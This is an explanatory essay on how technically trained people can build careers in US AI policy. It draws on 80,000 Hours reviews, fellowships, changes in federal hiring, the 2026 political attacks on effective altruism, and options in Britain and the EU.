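The engineer can also use these conversations to find out what they dislike about networking. Plenty of people hate a room full of strangers but are happy to talk to one person about a shared interest. Gordon, who works at Horizon, thinks one-to-one conversations are more useful anyway. He jokingly measures them in "microhires", each worth a one-in-a-million chance of a job, and gives a well-chosen coffee meeting 8,000 and a typical chat at a large networking event 600. So hating events shouldn't change the plan. If the engineer dreads even the coffee meetings, or resents having to win colleagues over, they should aim for a specialist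 or research role and avoid Congress.

Disliking networking could still hold them back. *Career success implications of political skill* (2009) examined pay, promotions and satisfaction among 191 employees in a wide range of occupations, and found that networking ability mattered more than the other parts of political skill. The study can't show that networking caused the success, since successful people also meet more people. But the engineer should probably expect to advance more slowly than an equally able colleague who enjoys networking, unless other people seek the engineer out for what they know.

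A placement of a couple of months would show an engineer how they react when a lawyer rewrites their memo or a month's work comes to nothing. Gordon calls an internship an experiment and tells interns to notice which tasks they enjoy. An experienced engineer might find a fellowship more realistic. If the engineer likes the research but hates the pace of Congress, they could try an agency or a think tank next. If they are unhappy in two very different places for the same reason, such as how much decisions depend on who knows whom, the problem is probably policy work itself.

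After a year in a job, an engineer should ask whether colleagues seek out their technical advice and whether they would want to do another five years. If colleagues value the advice but the engineer is exhausted, moving to a calmer institution may be enough. If the engineer enjoys the work but nobody uses their advice, they may need a different role or a good mentor. Blickle and colleagues describe political skill as partly learnable and cite a study in which mentoring improved people's networking ability, though they note that very few studies have looked at how people develop political skill.

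## Routes into AI policy and how the advice has changed

80,000 Hours describes two main routes into AI policy. On the institution-first route, you join a suitable institution early, advance by its standards, and then move towards the problem you care about. On the expertise-first route, you build a speciality outside government, perhaps at a university or think tank, and use it to enter government later.

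The routes build different career capital. Years inside an agency give you seniority, colleagues who trust you and knowledge of how decisions get made, but much of that is worth less if you leave. If you spend those years studying AI chips instead, you gain qualifications, publications and a reputation in the field, which companies and universities also value, but you may still not know how to get a rule through an agency. People with impressive careers in business, consulting or law can sometimes skip the lower ranks.

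In the 2023 profile, 80,000 Hours agrees with Karnofsky that almost any first job is acceptable on the institution-first route. It adds that early on, advancing should probably matter more than working on a pressing problem. People can also mix the routes, for example by leaving for law school and coming back at a higher level.

### Ways of getting in

80,000 Hours thinks highly of policy fellowships, which are funded, fixed-term placements in a government office or think tank. It mainly cautions that some require professional experience and others an advanced degree. Competition may be the bigger obstacle. *Head of US Policy*, a job advertisement from the AI governance research centre GovAI, mentions a fellowship that receives nearly 20,000 applications and has more than 100 participants a year, or roughly one place for every 200 applications. Fellowships open only to US citizens or experienced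 engineers probably have fewer applicants, but it would be unwise to plan on getting one.

Graduate school is a slower option. 80,000 Hours considers a policy master's, a law degree or a PhD particularly useful for climbing the federal bureaucracy, and suggests studying near Washington so you can work in policy at the same time. It warns that you could spend years on a degree without learning much about the job or the problem. An internship beforehand would help you find out whether the degree is worth it.

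A job in Congress is demanding and prestigious, and brings a lot of connections. You don't strictly need a graduate degree for it, but many staffers eventually get one because the agencies and think tanks they move to care more about formal credentials.

Campaign work is riskier. It often helps your career only if your candidate wins, and even then junior staff may not get a job in the area they care about. 80,000 Hours' later review, *US electoral politics*, is more positive. It compares campaigns to startups that have more work than people, so a capable newcomer can quickly take on a lot of responsibility. You still gain experience and contacts if your candidate loses.

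The profile also suggests entry-level jobs in the executive branch, although most people 80,000 Hours consulted thought it better to get a graduate degree first. Think tanks teach many of the skills that government uses, but their jobs are competitive and your reputation may become tied to your employer's. Think tanks also tend to have few positions between junior staff and senior staff, who have advanced degrees, so most junior researchers have to leave to move up.

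### Jobs in government and at AI companies

The later review, *AI policy in the US government*, gives many more details than the profile's few about which offices matter for AI. 80,000 Hours recommends the Commerce Department, which contains the agency that writes technical standards for AI and the one that controls chip exports. It thinks people underrate the congressional appropriations committees, which control funding for AI research and for the agencies. It also likes state governments, which act faster and attract fewer applicants, though a federal law could override their work.

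AI companies employ people with similar skills to lobby, write internal safety rules, and handle compliance. If the reporting rule for large training runs passed, for example, a compliance officer at each developer would have to work out which runs to report. 80,000 Hours thinks all of this work could be powerful, but notes that a company's own policies may be hard to enforce unless contracts back them up.

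By late 2026, 80,000 Hours had become more demanding of people working at frontier AI companies. In an episode called *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*, podcast host Rob Wiblin asked employees to consider whether their current role was their best opportunity, and to move if it wasn't. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode, he sees less and less need for help with purely commercial work. He still wants people inside the companies, but he wants more of them to object openly when their employer does something dangerous.

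### The advice against starting at the bottom

80,000 Hours published *AI policy in the US government* by June 2026, and probably not long before, since the June text mentions the coming midterm elections. It generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes exceptions for people who bring a lot of career capital from elsewhere or are already fairly senior civil servants.

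This is a smaller change from the 2023 advice than it seems. Hilton and Todd had already reported the view that a graduate degree would let you rise faster in an agency. The review also still recommends some junior jobs. It recommends think tanks, and it describes a common path in which you join the personal staff of a member of Congress who is active on AI and later move to a committee. It objects mainly to spending years working your way up through an agency.

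The review also leans towards building expertise first. 80,000 Hours says a job in industry or technical research is often worth more than a generic policy background. It tells people without such experience to take courses, write online about AI policy and arrange informal conversations. Someone trying to break into a new part of Washington might need 20 to 30 of these conversations.

### Whether fast AI progress explains the change

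80,000 Hours clearly worries that a job that takes fifteen years to become influential is a poor choice if AI is about to transform the world. Its 2026 podcast episode with Benjamin Todd, on why it was updating its career advice, cites leading AI researchers who saw a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research in 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AI that beats humans at almost all cognitive tasks by 2035 at more than 50%.

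The better route could depend on when the important decisions about AI policy are made. Suppose a fellowship gives you some influence whenever they come, while a slow climb through an agency gives you more, but only if they come after 2035. If there is an even chance of that, the climb has to offer more than twice the fellowship's influence to be the better choice, and if the chance is one in five, more than five times. A senior official might well have five times the influence of a junior staffer, but most people who start at the bottom never become senior officials, which lowers the expected influence of the climb.

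The review's only stated reason for the new advice is that promotion takes a long time. Short timelines would justify the advice, but other evidence points to a more modest explanation. The review still recommends law degrees and PhDs, which take years. *AI safety in national security*, another review that 80,000 Hours published in November 2026, warns that entry is slow but still presents the work as a promising option. The 2023 profile also covers pandemics, criminal justice and much else, while the later review covers only AI, so some of the difference may come from the narrower subject.

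According to 80,000 Hours, Todd considers three scenarios, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and thinks that not everyone needs to plan around the shortest timeline. He points out that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. A senior official can use their position now, so they would lose a lot by waiting. A graduate who rushes into the first available AI job may have little to contribute, and loses less by spending two years learning.

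There is also a good argument for building a career slowly, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025, describes policy windows, the unpredictable periods when a change suddenly becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Restrictions on cigarette advertising came nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Six weeks is too short to learn how Congress works, so the people who shape a law passed that quickly are mostly those who already have the contacts and knowledge.

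Electoral politics may be the best fit for people who expect rapid AI progress. You can start on a campaign within months and see the result within a year or two. 80,000 Hours also guesses that laws and institutions will keep humans at least partly in charge of political decisions for the foreseeable future, so who wins should still matter. But even after a quick win, you would need years to build influence as a new legislator.

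### What to learn, and who is giving the advice

A technical background is probably the most useful thing an outsider can bring. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* illustrates this with the American chip controls of October 2022, which restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials had agreed on what they wanted, but they needed someone who could see how a manufacturer would get around the rule.

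According to the same review, there are more jobs of this kind than qualified people to fill them, and even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be valuable in Washington. Candidates need to be able to follow a machine learning paper and explain it to a senator's staff. In many jobs, this matters more than being at the research frontier. The drawbacks are lower pay than in industry, less job security, and more time spent writing and talking about technology than building it.

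This advice has changed little. When the EU was about to pass its AI Act, 80,000 Hours was already reporting, in *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, that people in Washington said modest technical credentials were in demand. 80,000 Hours was trying to correct an impression it had given its readers that someone with a technical background should go into safety research.

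According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The US AI policy landscape* advises people early in their careers not to specialise narrowly in AI if it keeps them from building networks and practical knowledge. This is compatible with the previous advice, though it seems to conflict with it, because the two suit people who lack different things. A machine learning engineer already has the speciality and needs to learn how government works, whereas a politics graduate who spends two years reading about chip design may end up without an engineer's knowledge or a staffer's contacts.

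Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026), a study of 27 people who had held that post, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. The sample is small and includes only leaders, so it is weak evidence about beginners. Still, it is a reason to build expertise you would want to keep using, since a spell in government may not change the direction of your career.

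Several of these advisers also help to fill the jobs they write about. According to its recruitment post, the 80,000 Hours careers team advises individuals, runs a job board and headhunts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a careers website and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in government and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists in Congress. This work gives the advisers a good view of what employers want. It also means they hear a lot from people who got in through fellowships, and they have some reason to recommend their own programmes. An outsider should ask former fellows what happened to those who didn't get a permanent job.

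### Changes in federal hiring

Some of the older advice no longer works. The 2023 profile recommends the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which placed people with new graduate degrees in federal agencies for two years and often led to a permanent job. President Trump ordered its end in February 2025. The profile still recommended the programme that August, and the later review still mentioned it in June 2026, but 80,000 Hours had removed that mention by October. The loss affects people on both routes, because the programme was an established way to get from a degree to an agency career.

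Career officials also have less protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan to make it easier to dismiss those whose work influences policy. The federal personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. It created a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which the office expected to cover about 50,000 posts. Officials in this category cannot appeal against dismissal in the usual way. Those who draft AI rules are much more likely to be in it than those who process pensions, so the jobs that most interest readers of 80,000 Hours may be among the least secure.

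Whatever happens with AI, these changes strengthen the case against spending years working up through an agency. They may also make capable staff more valuable to the agencies that can still hire them. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

80,000 Hours also warns that past associations with a party, including donations, effectively limit people to that party for many jobs. They may also rule out political appointments while the other party holds the White House. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and working for a Republican makes it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa. People should therefore consider these effects before making a first donation or joining a campaign. Someone who wants to be able to work for either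 party could start at a company or a think tank without a strong political reputation.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Since September 2026, a link to 80,000 Hours may itself be a political liability. William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is also a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of the movement's members have spent years working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close ties to the movement. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists building up effective altruism among the top career paths.

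The attacks began after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the administration's main argument is that this view of AI would put the United States at risk of falling behind China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that groups linked to the movement were pushing for regulation that could make the country less competitive. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

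Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, as Nolan and Forlini report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). They also cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, which makes the movement an easy target for a Republican administration.

Supporters have mostly replied that the critics misunderstand effective altruism. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer points to $1.4 billion that donors have directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argues that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective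 Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

These replies fairly answer a White House memo that accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", but they don't address the argument about China. Luisa Rodriguez tries to answer that argument in a video she presents for 80,000 Hours. She argues that China's models are only months behind partly because Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, smuggle others in and copy American models. She thinks the United States could tackle all three with powers it already has, which would give it more time to test new models. If she is right, slowing down would do less harm than the administration fears, though much depends on how well the government could enforce the restrictions.

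The officials were attacking a movement and its influence on regulation, and they did not say who can get a federal job. But appointees choose many of their own staff, and they could easily hold a fellowship or a previous employer against an applicant. The risk is probably greatest for political jobs in a Republican administration. The attacks also make it harder to follow 80,000 Hours' warning against tying AI safety to one camp, since opponents have already linked the two to some extent. An applicant shouldn't hide a link to the movement, but it would help to have references and work that people outside it respect.

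### Britain and the European Union

80,000 Hours concentrates on the United States, and much of this advice doesn't apply elsewhere. For Britain, it recommends the Civil Service Fast Stream, which prepares people for leadership and is designed to get them there faster. The advice against starting in a junior role at an American agency is therefore less relevant in Britain. Working for a member of parliament is another way into policy, though it is less prestigious than working for a member of Congress.

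Britain also spends heavily on AI safety for its size. Wiblin estimates that the US government's centre for AI standards and testing costs about $15 million a year to run, and that Britain spends about 50 times as much relative to its economy. The AI Security Institute in London is worth serious consideration for technical people who could work in either country.

For work in the EU, 80,000 Hours suggests the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. It also expected implementing the AI Act to create jobs. Most permanent posts in EU institutions require citizenship of a member state, which rules out most British and American applicants.
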